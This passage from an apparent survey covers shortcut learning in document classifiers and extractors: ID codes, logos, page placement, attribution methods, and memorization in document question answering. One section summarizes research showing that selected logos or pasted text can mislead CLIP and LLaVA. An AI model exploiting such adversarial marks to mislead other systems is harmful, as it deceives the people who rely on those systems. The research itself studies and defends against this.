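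The abstract reports the ID codes as a separate finding, without a percentage. According to the abstract, codes of particular styles consistently appear in certain parts of the page, which would let a model predict the document type from the codes alone. Larson and Leach later confirmed that this works for most pages, using a classifier that saw only the codes. The 25 to 50% figure may include many predictions that depend on codes, but it is not an estimate of how many do.

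The same study compared nine attribution methods on ten classifiers and found that most explained document images poorly. Only Occlusion and DeepSHAP were relatively faithful to the models' behavior. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the page and records how much the output changes. DeepSHAP compares the model's output for a page with its output for reference pages and traces the difference back through the network.

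### DocXplain: removing one element at a time

A later method, *DocXplain* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024), builds the regions for documents without OCR, which often fails on handwriting. It first converts the page to black and white, then thickens the dark marks until neighboring marks merge, and treats each connected blob as a region. It does this three times, with different amounts of horizontal and vertical thickening, to obtain words, lines of text, and blocks or columns. It uses SLIC only to divide large elements such as tables and pictures, and divides the background with a regular grid.

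DocXplain then removes one region at a time, painting dark marks white and background black. The score of region *i* is the drop in the classifier's confidence divided by the region's area:

*S*ᵢ = (*f*(page) − *f*(page without region *i*)) / area of region *i*

The final map adds up the scores from the three divisions.

If one region contains exactly the ID code, the numerator is an erasure test on a single page, using the same white fill as Larson and Leach. The result differs from LIME's because the rest of the page stays intact. In the two-cue example, removing the stamp lowers the probability by only 0.094, while LIME's coefficient is 0.27. LIME also counts altered pages where the wording is hidden and the stamp is the only cue left. As in any erasure test, a small drop in DocXplain therefore doesn't rule out heavy reliance on the stamp.

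Dividing the score by area makes small marks more visible, which helps find ID codes but makes the map easy to misread. Suppose that removing a code of 100 pixels lowers the confidence by 0.05, and removing a paragraph of 5,000 pixels lowers it by 0.50. The code's score per pixel is five times the paragraph's, although removing the paragraph lowers the confidence ten times as much.

Saifullah and colleagues compared DocXplain with nine other methods, including LIME with SLIC regions, on ten classifiers. They removed small patches in the order given by each map and tracked the classifier's confidence relative to removing them in random order. DocXplain's order separated important from unimportant patches best on most models. Its maps generally highlighted the same areas as Occlusion's but had sharper boundaries. None of the evaluation measures tests whether a map finds a known shortcut, so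 a high score doesn't guarantee that a method will find the codes.

### DocVCE: changing the page until the prediction flips

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a page that the classifier assigns to a different type. Ideally, it is the smallest realistic change with that effect. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), in *DocVCE*, generate such pages with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise in many small steps:

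1. Compress the page and add noise, but not enough to lose the original completely.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, nudge the image toward the new type, using the gradient of the classifier's output, and also back toward the original page.
3. Divide the result into quarters and restore the original content one quarter at a time. If the prediction stays at the new type and its probability changes by less than 0.1, keep the original content. Otherwise, split the quarter into four and try again, down to squares 16 pixels wide.

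Guiding the diffusion model with the classifier's unfiltered gradients tends to produce adversarial examples, images that change the prediction through meaningless pixel patterns. DocVCE therefore discards classifier gradients that point in a very different direction from the diffusion model's own, because the diffusion model has learned what each document type looks like.

On 10,000 test pages from RVL-CDIP, DocVCE changed the classifier's prediction to the chosen type for 84.5% of pages with a ResNet-50, 98.6% with ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and 99.1% with DiT. Step 3 removed about three quarters of the total pixel change. In one example, step 2 altered a letter's title, header and signature to turn it into a memo, and step 3 showed that the new header alone was enough to change the prediction.

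The ID codes appeared among the changes without anyone specifying them. On one page, the signature and date disappeared and new ID numbers appeared in the bottom corners. Saifullah and colleagues also show RVL-CDIP pages where inserting or deleting ID numbers alone flipped the prediction.

The inserted codes are particularly informative because they add misleading evidence rather than just removing evidence. Inserting codes is close to swapping them between pages, which is a harsher test than erasing them. But Saifullah and colleagues show only a few examples and don't report how often codes alone flipped the prediction.

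Such a flip also doesn't show why the classifier chose the original type. A code typical of emails might make the classifier assign a letter to the wrong type even if it had first recognized the letter by its salutation. The change may not be the smallest possible either, because step 3 tries the squares in a fixed order and another order could leave different changes in place.

### DocXEval: words, positions and image separately

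LIME with OCR boxes, DocXplain and DocVCE all explain image models. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) covers two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two multimodal models, LiLT (words and positions) and LayoutLMv3. It gives separate scores to a word's identity, its place in the reading order, its coordinates on the page, and patches of the image. Separate scores matter for ID codes because a stamp's digits and its position are different cues.

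The study compared 13 attribution methods on eight datasets, and Occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable overall. The other two leading methods were Integrated Gradients and raw attention. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, while raw attention uses the weights the network gives to parts of the input.

These three methods often disagree. On one budget page, Integrated Gradients gave the ID number's text a strong positive score and its coordinates a negative one, and the total was strongly negative. Occlusion attributed the same prediction mainly to the visual layout and the positions of words such as table headers. Across RVL-CDIP, up to 80% of the most important features came from the image under raw attention, while Integrated Gradients put most of the importance on the text.

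A negative total implies that the code made "budget" less likely on that page. If so, erasing the code should raise the model's confidence in "budget", which can be tested.

Saifullah and colleagues also counted which words most often had the highest scores for each document type. The lists included "Dear" for letters, but also "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" for several types. Such a count would rarely show ID codes, because each page has its own number. Even if the code were the most important word on every page, no single number would reach the top of the list. Grouping numbers by format or first digits would avoid this problem.

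For each kind of input, Saifullah and colleagues tried several replacements for hidden content and chose the one that lowered accuracy least. They assumed that larger losses were more likely due to unfamiliar input. The assumption is imperfect, since a replacement may also lower accuracy less because it leaves some information behind. Still, comparing several fillings in an erasure test, such as white rectangles and paper texture, could help show how much of the loss comes from the filling and how much from the missing code.

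### What still needs an erasure test

A high rank for the code doesn't mean that the prediction depends on it. The code ranked first on a quarter of Telnoff and colleagues' pages, yet erasing all codes lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by only about three points in Larson and Leach's test. The samples differ, but the results are compatible because a code can have the largest coefficient on a page while the other regions together are enough to produce the same prediction without it.

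A low rank is even weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the code, as SLIC's results show. Wrongly concluding that it ignores the code is the more dangerous mistake when checking a classifier before use, because a map that highlights plausible headers and tables looks reassuring.

An attribution map cannot show that a cue is spurious, because its scores contain no information about documents from other sources. To find that out, someone has to know how the mark got onto the page or test the classifier on pages where the mark has a different meaning.

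Attribution is therefore most useful for finding candidate shortcuts. Once a map highlights a mark in the margin, erasing that mark across the whole test set can show how many predictions change. Telnoff and colleagues could have started with the 15 pages where the code ranked first, but they don't report whether those predictions change without the code.

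## Logos and issuer names

ID codes have nothing to do with what a document is, so they don't help a model classify pages from other sources. Logos are harder to judge because companies use them to show who sent a document, and whether a model should use the logo depends on its task.

### When a logo is sound evidence

A company's logo is some of the best evidence of who issued an invoice, and it identifies the company in any archive. But the logo appears on everything the company sends, including letters and brochures, so it is poor evidence that a page is an invoice. It predicts the document type only in archives where most of the company's documents happen to be of one type.

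If two companies' logos were swapped, a model that identifies the issuer should change its answer, but one that identifies the document type should not.

Suppose an accounts department has archived 20,000 pages, half of them invoices. Northgate, an invented haulage company, issued 392 of the invoices and 8 letters. Its logo is therefore 49 times as common on invoices as on other pages, which adds ln 49 = 3.89 to the log-odds of "invoice". If the wording is right 90% of the time, as in the two-cue example in the first section, the wording shifts them by only 2.20. A classifier that combined the two cues ideally would label every Northgate page an invoice, with a probability of 84% even when the wording indicated a letter.

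Now suppose the company's legal department uses the same classifier on its own mail from Northgate, which is mostly letters:

| Northgate pages | Accuracy with logo and wording | Accuracy with wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts archive: 392 invoices, 8 letters | 98% | 90% |
| Legal department: 30 invoices, 70 letters | 30% | 90% |

The accounts archive gives little warning of this, since the eight misclassified letters are only 0.04% of its pages.

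Some logos fall between these cases. A newspaper's masthead is a reasonable cue for a news article, because newspapers mostly publish articles. But the newspaper may also print its masthead on invoices to advertisers, and in an advertiser's accounts archive, a classifier that relied on this cue would mistake those invoices for articles.

### Invoices from familiar suppliers

The best evidence from business documents comes from question answering, where a model receives a page and a question, such as who the supplier is, and answers in text. In *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 37,669 documents from 6,574 suppliers to find out whether such a model reveals whose invoices it was trained on. Documents from one supplier usually look alike. For example, Katz Television's invoices share a logo and a similar layout.

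Their model, VT5, combines a language model with word positions and image features from DiT. They trained it on invoices from some of the suppliers and tested it on new invoices, half from those suppliers and half from others.

In a second test, they asked for a supplier's name after blurring it in the image and deleting exact and approximate matches from the OCR text. They left the rest of the page unchanged. A model that still gave the right name must have used something other than the printed name.

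| Test | Suppliers in training | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, before training on invoices | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| All questions, after training on invoices | 85.9% | 76.5% |
| Supplier's name, with the name hidden | 3.55% of 1,333 pages | 0.17% of 1,178 pages |
| Supplier's email, with the email hidden | 13.1% of 133 pages | 0% of 8 pages |

The first row shows that the two groups of invoices were about equally hard for a model that had not trained on either. The 9.4-point gap in the second row therefore comes from familiarity with the suppliers. Much of what the model learned about them may be useful, such as where a particular supplier prints the total, but a firm that tested the model only on familiar suppliers would overestimate its accuracy on invoices from new ones.

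The hidden-name test gives clearer evidence that the model stored facts about suppliers, although the effect is small. The model recovered the name on about 47 pages, compared with none before it was trained on invoices. The 0.17% for other suppliers is probably due to names that weren't fully hidden. On one station's invoices, for instance, the name was removed but the web address containing it remained.

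The email result looks stronger but is harder to interpret. The supplier's name was still on the page, so the model could have linked it to an address seen in training, or pieced the address together from other text. A score that gives credit for near misses was higher for the eight pages from other suppliers (39.9 out of 100) than for the 133 pages from familiar ones (32.7). Eight pages are also too few for a comparison.

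### Shared layout or memorized text

A model could recover a supplier's hidden name by recognizing the supplier from the look of the page, or by repeating an answer from training that has little to do with the page.

In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024), Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues favor recognition as the explanation for Tito and colleagues' results. A supplier's name and email appear on many invoices with the same layout, formatting, logo and fields, so a model can infer them from the design of a new invoice. Pinto and colleagues count this as generalization rather than memorization. By the swap test, the design is also sound evidence of who issued the page, although the inference could fail if another company used a similar design.

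The hidden-name test cannot confirm this explanation. A model that always guessed the same few supplier names would sometimes be right about suppliers in the training set and never about others, as in the table. Tito and colleagues found five suppliers whose names the model gave correctly on every page. Ruling out guessing would require knowing how often the model gave those five names for other companies' invoices.

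For tax numbers, the model clearly repeated stored text. Tito and colleagues asked it for the tax number on invoices that didn't show one, from suppliers outside the training set. The model answered 280 times with the tax number of Airborne Express, a supplier in the training set. Its next most common answer appeared 45 times. The invoices came from many other companies, so a resemblance to Airborne's design can hardly explain the answers. Few training questions were about tax numbers, and the model seems to have fallen back on one it had memorized.

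Pinto and colleagues tested whether models memorize answers from training documents or infer them. They used DocVQA, a set of scanned industry documents with questions whose answers are printed on the page. They chose 4,654 questions, checked by hand that each answer could be removed cleanly, and covered it with a white box. Then they trained each model twice, once with these questions and once without. If both versions gave the hidden answer, the model could infer it without having seen that example. They counted an answer as memorized if only the version trained on the question gave it.

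At its highest resolution, Donut had memorized 63 answers, and another model, Pix2Struct, had memorized about 94. The answers that both versions recovered included page numbers and the names of organizations that occur often in the documents. A model can therefore output a frequent issuer's name without having memorized the particular page.

They also removed all the text from the pages, leaving only the layout, pictures and logos. The number of memorized answers fell to 26 for Donut and 27 for Pix2Struct. When they paired each question with an unrelated page, Donut still gave 4 of the original answers and Pix2Struct gave 21. Donut therefore seems to rely on the look of the page, while Pix2Struct may have needed little more than the question. Neither test separates the effect of logos from that of the rest of the page design.

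Donut memorized 756 answers at the lowest training resolution, twelve times as many as at the highest. Pinto and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot read the answer reduces its training error by memorizing it. Image classifiers that shrink pages to 224 by 224 pixels may rely on logos for a similar reason, since a large logo can still be recognizable when the small print is unreadable.

Both groups reduced this memorization. Pinto and colleagues added copies of the training pages with the answer covered and taught the models to reply that it was not present. This left 2 memorized answers for Donut and none for the other models, and test scores rose slightly. Tito and colleagues limited how much any one supplier's data could change the model's weights and added random noise to the updates. The model then recovered almost no hidden names, but its overall accuracy fell from 81% to 60%.

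### Logos that mislead vision-language models

A model can also pick up associations with logos before anyone trains it on documents. CLIP and similar models learn from images and captions collected from the web, where logos are everywhere. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), in *SLANT*, developed a way to search for logos that such a model wrongly associates with an object or a quality:

1. Collect logos. They used CLIP to pick out the images that most resembled logos from a large web collection, which gave about 87,000. In a sample of 200, about 2% were something else.
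2. Paste one logo into the corner of each image in a test set.
3. Measure the share of images that the model now assigns to the target class, for example "traffic light".
4. Repeat this for every logo and keep the 50 with the highest shares.
5. Remove by hand any logo that really shows the target, such as a drawing of a traffic light.

They tried this on three tasks, with up to four logos on each image. They also tested two remedies that need no retraining. Cropping cuts the image into five overlapping parts, adds a mirror image of each, and averages the model's outputs over all ten, so that a logo in one corner has less influence. Masking uses an object detector to find logos and covers them with black boxes.

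| Task | Effect of the logos | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful memes | Two of three classifiers fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and missed nearly all hateful memes | Masking |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Accuracy fell, and in some cases almost none of the images assigned to the target class belonged there | Cropping |
| Choosing between a positive and a negative adjective for a face | CLIP chose the negative adjective almost every time | About equal |

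In the adjective task, a single logo raised the share of faces that CLIP called greedy by about 40 percentage points. Logos chosen for their effect on CLIP also influenced LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. Anyone who knows of such a logo could use it to mislead a model.

These results are worst cases, because the search kept the 50 strongest of 87,000 logos. Logos drawn at random from the same collection had no significant effect. The results show that misleading logos exist for these models, but not that an ordinary letterhead would change a prediction. A classifier trained on an archive like the one in the Northgate example differs from these models because it learns the link between logo and document type directly from its training pages.

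The "iPod" object class closely resembles the supplier problem. For this class, the search kept returning the Apple logo. The association is factual because Apple makes iPods, but pasting the logo onto a photograph of something else doesn't make that object an iPod. Similarly, Northgate sends invoices, but having its logo on a letter doesn't make the letter an invoice.

Neither cropping nor masking fully restored performance in every case. Cropping did worse on memes, probably because it cut away words the classifier needed. Documents have the same problem, since an invoice's heading and total may be at opposite ends of the page. Masking seems better for classifying documents by type, provided the detector can tell a logo from a heading. A system that must also name the issuer would need an unmasked copy for that.

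Qraitem and colleagues point out that associations with logos can change as companies run new campaigns or public opinion shifts. A list of logos that mislead one model may therefore not apply to a version trained on newer data.

### Names in logos and names that are not there

Most company logos contain the company's name, so a model that responds to a logo may be responding to the design or to the lettering. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text, graphics with text and graphics without text. Plain text misled the models most, followed by graphics with text. Graphics without text had the weakest effect, but it was still substantial.

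In any test of this kind, the added mark might cause errors just by covering something important. They therefore counted only images that the model still classified correctly when a blank patch covered the same spot.

Text misled larger networks more easily, probably because they read it better. Training on a more carefully filtered web collection made little difference. Describing the added mark in the prompt reduced the rate at which it misled the networks by up to 15%, and helped least with graphics that contained no text.

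For documents, this suggests that covering the graphic part of a logo would leave much of the cue in place. The issuer's name usually appears again in the address block, and a text model can learn to associate "Northgate" with invoices without access to the logo.

Models may also supply a name that the page does not contain. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on logos that consist only of a symbol. The models reported text that was not there for 53% to 66% of these logos, typically the brand name. They read at least 99.5% of text-only logos correctly. Telling the models to extract only visible text did not solve the problem.

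Whether this is an error again depends on the question. Recognizing the symbol helps someone who wants to know which company sent an invoice, but it would give a wrong answer to an auditor who needs to know whether the company's legal name is printed there, as tax rules may require. In LLaVA, Li and colleagues traced the behavior to a small part of the layer that passes image features to the language model. Switching off 32 of that layer's output dimensions greatly reduced the invented text, and the model could still read real text largely as well as before.

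### Testing document-type classifiers

None of these studies measures whether a logo changes the predicted type of a document. Tito and colleagues tested question answering, as did Pinto and colleagues, and the work on web logos used photographs, memes and isolated logos. There appears to be no published test that erases or swaps logos on document pages and measures the effect on a type classifier. In their audit of RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach erased ID codes but not logos. DocVCE could reveal that a classifier relies on a logo without anyone specifying the logo in advance, but the changes Saifullah and colleagues describe involve headers, signatures, dates, ID codes and fonts.

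There are still reasons to suspect that type classifiers use logos. Larson and Leach classified RVL-CDIP pages with some of the same networks, CLIP and Donut. Classifiers could also use logos on this benchmark because 68.75% of its invoice test pages have a duplicate, or a page with the same template, in the training set, and pages with the same template probably often come from the same issuer. Harley and colleagues' search for similar pages returned ten with the same letterhead, which suggests that a network trained on this archive represents letterheads.

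An erasure test like the one for ID codes could easily miss the problem, because ID codes are on 92% of pages while any one logo is on very few. In the Northgate example, erasing the logo would lower accuracy from 98% to 90% on Northgate's pages, but by only 0.16 points on the whole archive. But pasting the logo onto the 10,000 pages that are not invoices would make the classifier label all of them as invoices. A useful test would therefore include swaps, report results for each issuer separately, and cover names and addresses as well as logos.

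Researchers could do this without altering any pages by using Tito and colleagues' design. They would group an archive by issuer, keep some issuers out of training, and compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar issuers. They could use a zero-shot model to check that both groups are equally hard. The most informative pages would be documents of a type that a familiar issuer rarely sends, like Northgate's eight letters. A classifier that relies on wording should classify those letters about as accurately as letters from other issuers.

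## Fixed page placement

Documents of one type often have the same element in the same place. Invoices tend to have the total near the bottom, and letters have the letterhead at the top. A model can learn these positions instead of the content. Covering logos or ID codes doesn't prevent this, because the remaining elements are still in the same places.

### How position gets into a model

In principle, a convolutional network cannot detect where something is on the page. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, and most modern designs then reduce each filter's output to its average or maximum over the page. AlexNet, an older design, is an exception because its last layers have separate weights for each location.

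In practice, CNNs can infer position from the image border. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch in either the top left or the bottom right corner of an image. A network with a single five-pixel-wide filter learned to distinguish the two cases perfectly.

Networks usually surround the image with zeros, a step called zero padding, so that a filter can also be centered on the outermost pixels. Suppose a filter copies each bright pixel two pixels up and two to the left. A copy from the top left corner lands outside the output and disappears, while a copy from the bottom right corner remains. The maximum over the output therefore shows which corner was bright.

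In a network with many layers, this border effect reaches the whole page. A ResNet-18 could still classify the patch's location when the patch was 128 pixels from the border, and no pixel in a 224 by 224 image is more than 112 pixels from the border. Averaging each channel over the page doesn't erase the position information because, according to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), networks encode position channel by channel.

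Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained only to recognize objects also encode position. They froze each network and trained one small extra layer to predict the horizontal position of every point from the network's features. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the extra layer had just the image as input. The networks' features therefore contain position information, though this doesn't show that the networks' own predictions depend on it.

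The two groups disagree about networks without padding. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation to 0.38, and in a 2021 follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that networks cannot encode position without padding. Kayhan and van Gemert found that networks without padding exploit position the most, because even fewer of a filter's weights reach the outermost pixels.

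Transformers receive position explicitly. A vision transformer such as DiT cuts the page into square patches and adds a vector to each patch for its place in the grid. LayoutLM does something similar for words. Xu and colleagues gave it two tables of learned vectors, *X* for horizontal and *Y* for vertical coordinates, with coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1,000. For a word whose box has its upper left corner at (*x*₀, *y*₀) and its lower right corner at (*x*₁, *y*₁), the layout part of the input is

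*X*(*x*₀) + *Y*(*y*₀) + *X*(*x*₁) + *Y*(*y*₁)

Xu and colleagues describe this as relative position, though it is relative to the page rather than to other words. *LiLT* (2022) adds the width and height of the box and processes layout separately from text, while *LAMBERT* (2020) divides all coordinates by the page height. Both still locate each word relative to the whole page.

Xu and colleagues wanted LayoutLM to learn, for example, that the value in a form is usually to the right of its label or below it. The model can learn this by comparing the position vectors of two words. It can also learn that a number with a certain *Y* vector is the total. If the total never moves in the training archive, both rules fit the training data equally well.

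Even a text model such as BERT, which receives no coordinates, has some information about where words appear on the page. Its input is in reading order, so the first words usually come from the top of the page.

### A total that moves up the page

Suppose the total is always near *y* = 850 in the training archive and at *y* = 400 in a new supplier's layout. On both pages, the label "Total" is 10 units high, and the center of the amount is 80 units to the right of the label's center. The offset from the label, measured in label heights, is

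*z* = (center of value − center of label) / height of label

| | Training archive | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Center of label | (700, 850) | (300, 400) |
| Center of amount | (780, 850) | (380, 400) |
| Offset *z* | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |

A rule that looks for an amount near *y* = 850 finds nothing on the new page, or something else, such as a bank account number in the footer. A rule based on the offset works on both pages, even if the new supplier prints everything at 1.5 times the size, since 120 / 15 is still 8.

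The offset has limits too. If the subtotal and the tax are on the lines above, with labels of the same size, their amounts also have an offset of (8, 0), and only the wording of the labels distinguishes them. The offset stays the same when the label and amount move together, but if a third supplier prints the amount 20 units below the label, it becomes (0, 2).

### Offsets in a system for financial documents

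*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) uses this formula to decide which values a bank can accept without human review. A vision-language model reads the fields from the page. A second model then estimates the probability that each value is correct, using 34 features, 15 of them about layout.

The system chooses the label using only geometry. It takes the nearest word to the left on the same line or, if there is none, a word directly above. If neither exists, it measures the offset from the page center, so in that case it relies on absolute position.

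The system then looks for earlier documents with a similar layout by dividing each page into a 32 by 32 grid and comparing which cells contain text. If the field usually had a similar offset in those documents, the value gets a high layout score. The grid uses page coordinates, so absolute position also affects which documents it compares.

Jin and colleagues include a score based on absolute position, which they call a weak baseline, but they use it only as one of 34 features and don't report how well it works alone. Their reason for preferring offsets is sound, since offsets don't change when the content shifts or is enlarged, but they haven't measured the size of the advantage.

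The vision-language models' own confidence signals separated correct from wrong values with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.74, while the full system reached at least 0.90. Layout features account for 49% of the influence on the second model's output. The most influential of these was the number of similar earlier documents, and the scores based on offsets also contributed consistently. When a layout is unlike any the system has stored, it can compare the offset only with the field's typical offset across all documents. The layout features then add little, and the estimate depends mainly on other features, such as how legible the value is.

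### Planted positional shortcuts

Experiments with artificial images can show whether a network relies on position when another rule is available. Kayhan and van Gemert drew a red and a green block on a black background. The task was to classify each image by whether the red block was to the left of the green one, regardless of their height in the image. But in the 2,000 training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

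They compared four ways of treating the border. The second column of the table shows how many weights of a filter five pixels wide are ever applied to the outermost pixel in a row.

| Border treatment | Weights that reach the outermost pixel | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 of 5 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 3 of 5 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
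| Border filled from the opposite side | 5 of 5 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 5 of 5 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network followed height rather than color order on more than 90% of reversed images. Wider padding lets every weight reach every pixel, so the network had to use the colors. It then scored about 10 points lower where height was a reliable cue and 81 points higher where height was misleading.

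The shortcut shows up so clearly because this is a swap test. A document classifier with wider padding might still detect position from the page's own margins and headings.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, used an erasure test to compare architectures. They added an identical white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, in a different place for each class, so the square indicated the class only by its location. They used four standard sets of small images, showing handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects.

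All the models were nearly perfect on test images with the square and much worse without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer, were in between. Higher learning rates and longer training both made the drop in accuracy larger.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added vision transformers without position vectors in a conference version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. According to the main text, these transformers came close to the convolutional networks, while those with position vectors relied most on the square, which makes sense if the vectors make location easy to learn. But the abstract describes the transformers without position vectors as the ones that almost entirely ignored the real image features.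 The conclusion matches the main text, so the abstract is probably wrong. The paper shows the size of the differences only in charts.

The ranking of architectures may also partly reflect how well each one learns the images themselves. Suppose a transformer trained without squares would classify 70% of the ordinary images correctly and a convolutional network 90%. With the square, both score nearly 100%, so the transformer's accuracy would fall by at least 30 points and the convolutional network's by only 10, even if each had learned as much about the images as it could. Neither version reports the accuracy of models trained without squares, which would settle this.

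### Moving fields on invoices and receipts

*Robustness Evaluation of Transformer-based Form Field Extractors via Form Attacks* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest of these tests on real documents. The researchers trained LayoutLM and BERT to find fields such as the due date or the total, then changed the test documents in 14 ways without retraining the models. They altered the OCR words and coordinates but not the page image, which neither model used.

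The 158 training invoices and 338 test invoices came from different vendors. The receipts came from SROIE, a public dataset, and no company appeared in both training and testing. The scores are F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values that the model finds.

| Documents | Change | LayoutLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | None | 70.0 | 57.8 |
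| Invoices | White margins added | 68.9 | – |
| Invoices | Fields trade places, with their labels | 58.8 | 54.4 |
| Invoices | Words given in random order | 55.9 | 38.6 |
| Receipts | None | 80.9 | 74.3 |
| Receipts | Company and address moved to the bottom | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Receipts | Words given in random order | 42.2 | 37.0 |

The margins were up to 30% of the page size on each side. In the worked example, they could move the total from *y* = 850 to anywhere between 654 and 885. LayoutLM lost only 1.1 points, so it wasn't relying on exact page coordinates.

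Swapping fields caused much larger losses. If the invoice number and invoice date swap places, each value still has its label beside it, so a rule based on the label should still work. LayoutLM nevertheless lost 11.2 points. BERT lost only 3.4, presumably because the word order changed. Most of LayoutLM's loss therefore seems to come from its use of coordinates, probably because it relies on where a field usually appears relative to the rest of the invoice.

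Dependence on placement is stronger for receipts. In SROIE, the company and address are always at the top and have no printed labels. When Xue and colleagues moved them to the bottom, LayoutLM's score for the company fell by about 60 points to 21.6, and its score for the address fell by about 68 points to 1.7. These two losses account for the entire 32-point drop in the average over the four fields. The model had apparently not learned to find an address by its wording, even though a street address is recognizable anywhere on a page.

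BERT receives no coordinates, but it lost 28.3 points, almost as much as LayoutLM, which lost 31.2. On receipts, word order was enough for it to learn that the company comes first. Removing coordinates from a model's input therefore doesn't remove a shortcut based on placement.

The results for random word order are harder to interpret. LayoutLM's scores for company and address fell to zero, even though the coordinates still placed both at the top. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to word order. But a value counted as correct only if it matched the true text exactly, so an address assembled from shuffled words may be marked wrong even when the model has found every word.

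### Layout shifts in Do-GOOD

Two years later, He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Do-GOOD*, tested document-type classification as well as form reading. Do-GOOD is a set of altered test documents for five models that were then current. For layout, they used two kinds of change:

- Merging enlarges the box around each word slightly and joins boxes that overlap, so that several words share one large box.
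- Moving puts a piece of text in an empty part of the page. They chose text that the model still labeled correctly after they had shuffled the boxes many times.

The table shows accuracy in classifying document types on RVL-CDIP and F1 for form reading on FUNSD, a set of 199 scanned forms taken from RVL-CDIP. On FUNSD, the model labels each word as part of a question, an answer, a header or something else.

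| Model | RVL-CDIP, original | RVL-CDIP, changed layout | FUNSD, original | FUNSD, changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 94.4% | 54.8% | 82.8 | 54.6 |
| LiLT | 95.7% | 51.2% | 88.3 | 68.8 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 95.3% | 64.8% | 89.9 | 81.3 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 95.4% | 81.1% | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| BROS | 90.1% | 80.6% | 89.0 | 84.4 |

Fixed placement probably doesn't explain all of the very large losses on RVL-CDIP. The example He and colleagues show for this test has merged boxes. Merging makes positions less precise and produces boxes much larger than any word, which were absent from the models' training data. This could also lower the accuracy of a model that used layout only in legitimate ways, such as detecting columns. Merging boxes vertically lowered accuracy more than merging them horizontally, so the line a word is on seems to matter more than its place within the line.

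FUNSD is a better test of placement because He and colleagues report detailed results for moved text. BROS mislabeled 1.8% of questions and answers and LayoutLMv3 4.1%, compared with 42.3% for LayoutLM. He and colleagues used each model to help choose which text to move, so the test sets differed, but LayoutLM also did worst on those built with the other models.

He and colleagues suggest that BROS did well partly because it encodes the positions of words relative to each other. The other results fit this explanation. LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3 also use the distances between words, whereas LayoutLM and LiLT, which lost the most on both datasets, use only page coordinates. But the models also differ in their pretraining and their use of the page image, so this evidence is only suggestive. A proper test would be to train one architecture twice, once with relative positions and once with page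 coordinates.

Error rates on headers ranged from 59% for LiLT to 100% for BROS and LayoutLMv3. He and colleagues infer that the models recognize headers largely by their location. But a header is partly defined by its location, since it stands above what it introduces. If someone moves the words "Shipping details" to an empty corner, "header" may no longer be the right label.

### When placement is real evidence

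The main objection to treating position as a shortcut is that it can be valid evidence of a document's type. Kayhan and van Gemert, who designed a way to remove absolute position, write that a network should use it where it distinguishes the classes. For example, a letterhead at the top and a signature near the bottom are good evidence of a letter in almost any office. By the definition in the first section, a position is spurious only if its link to the document type does not hold elsewhere, as with the place where a law firm stamped its ID codes.

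Jin and colleagues describe two errors that show how useful placement can be. In one, a vision-language model identified the sender as the customer to be billed, with a stated confidence of 0.988. The name was in the letterhead, where the customer rarely appears, and the full system lowered the probability to 0.145. In the other, the model mistook a print date in the footer for the date of issue. The model had read the date correctly, so only the date's position suggested that it was the wrong one. The full system gave it a probability of 0.083.

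Layout may also help with unfamiliar vendors. On Xue and colleagues' invoices, LayoutLM scored 12.2 points higher than BERT for vendors that neither model had trained on, and it was still 4.4 points ahead after the fields had swapped positions. Some of this lead may come from LayoutLM's additional pretraining on scanned documents, since BERT's pretraining used ordinary text.

For a direct test, He and colleagues removed the layout input from a trained LayoutLMv3:

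| Task | With layout | Without layout |
|---|---|---|
| Form reading (FUNSD, F1) | 90.3 | 29.9 |
| Document type (RVL-CDIP, accuracy) | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Question answering (DocVQA, score out of 100) | 78.8 | 78.8 |

These figures measure how much a trained model depends on layout, which can be far more than layout improves accuracy, as the retraining tests with ID codes showed. He and colleagues didn't retrain LayoutLMv3 without layout, but the RVL-CDIP results in the first section allow a rough comparison. LayoutLM without the page image scored only 1.1 points higher than BERT, which doesn't use coordinates, so coordinates seem to add about one point on that benchmark rather than 18.

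Someone building a document-type classifier might give up that point to reduce dependence on fixed coordinates, although word order would still carry some information about placement. For field extraction, the 12-point lead on new vendors is a strong reason to keep layout. Measuring position from nearby labels is then more promising than using page coordinates, but the size of its advantage has not been measured.

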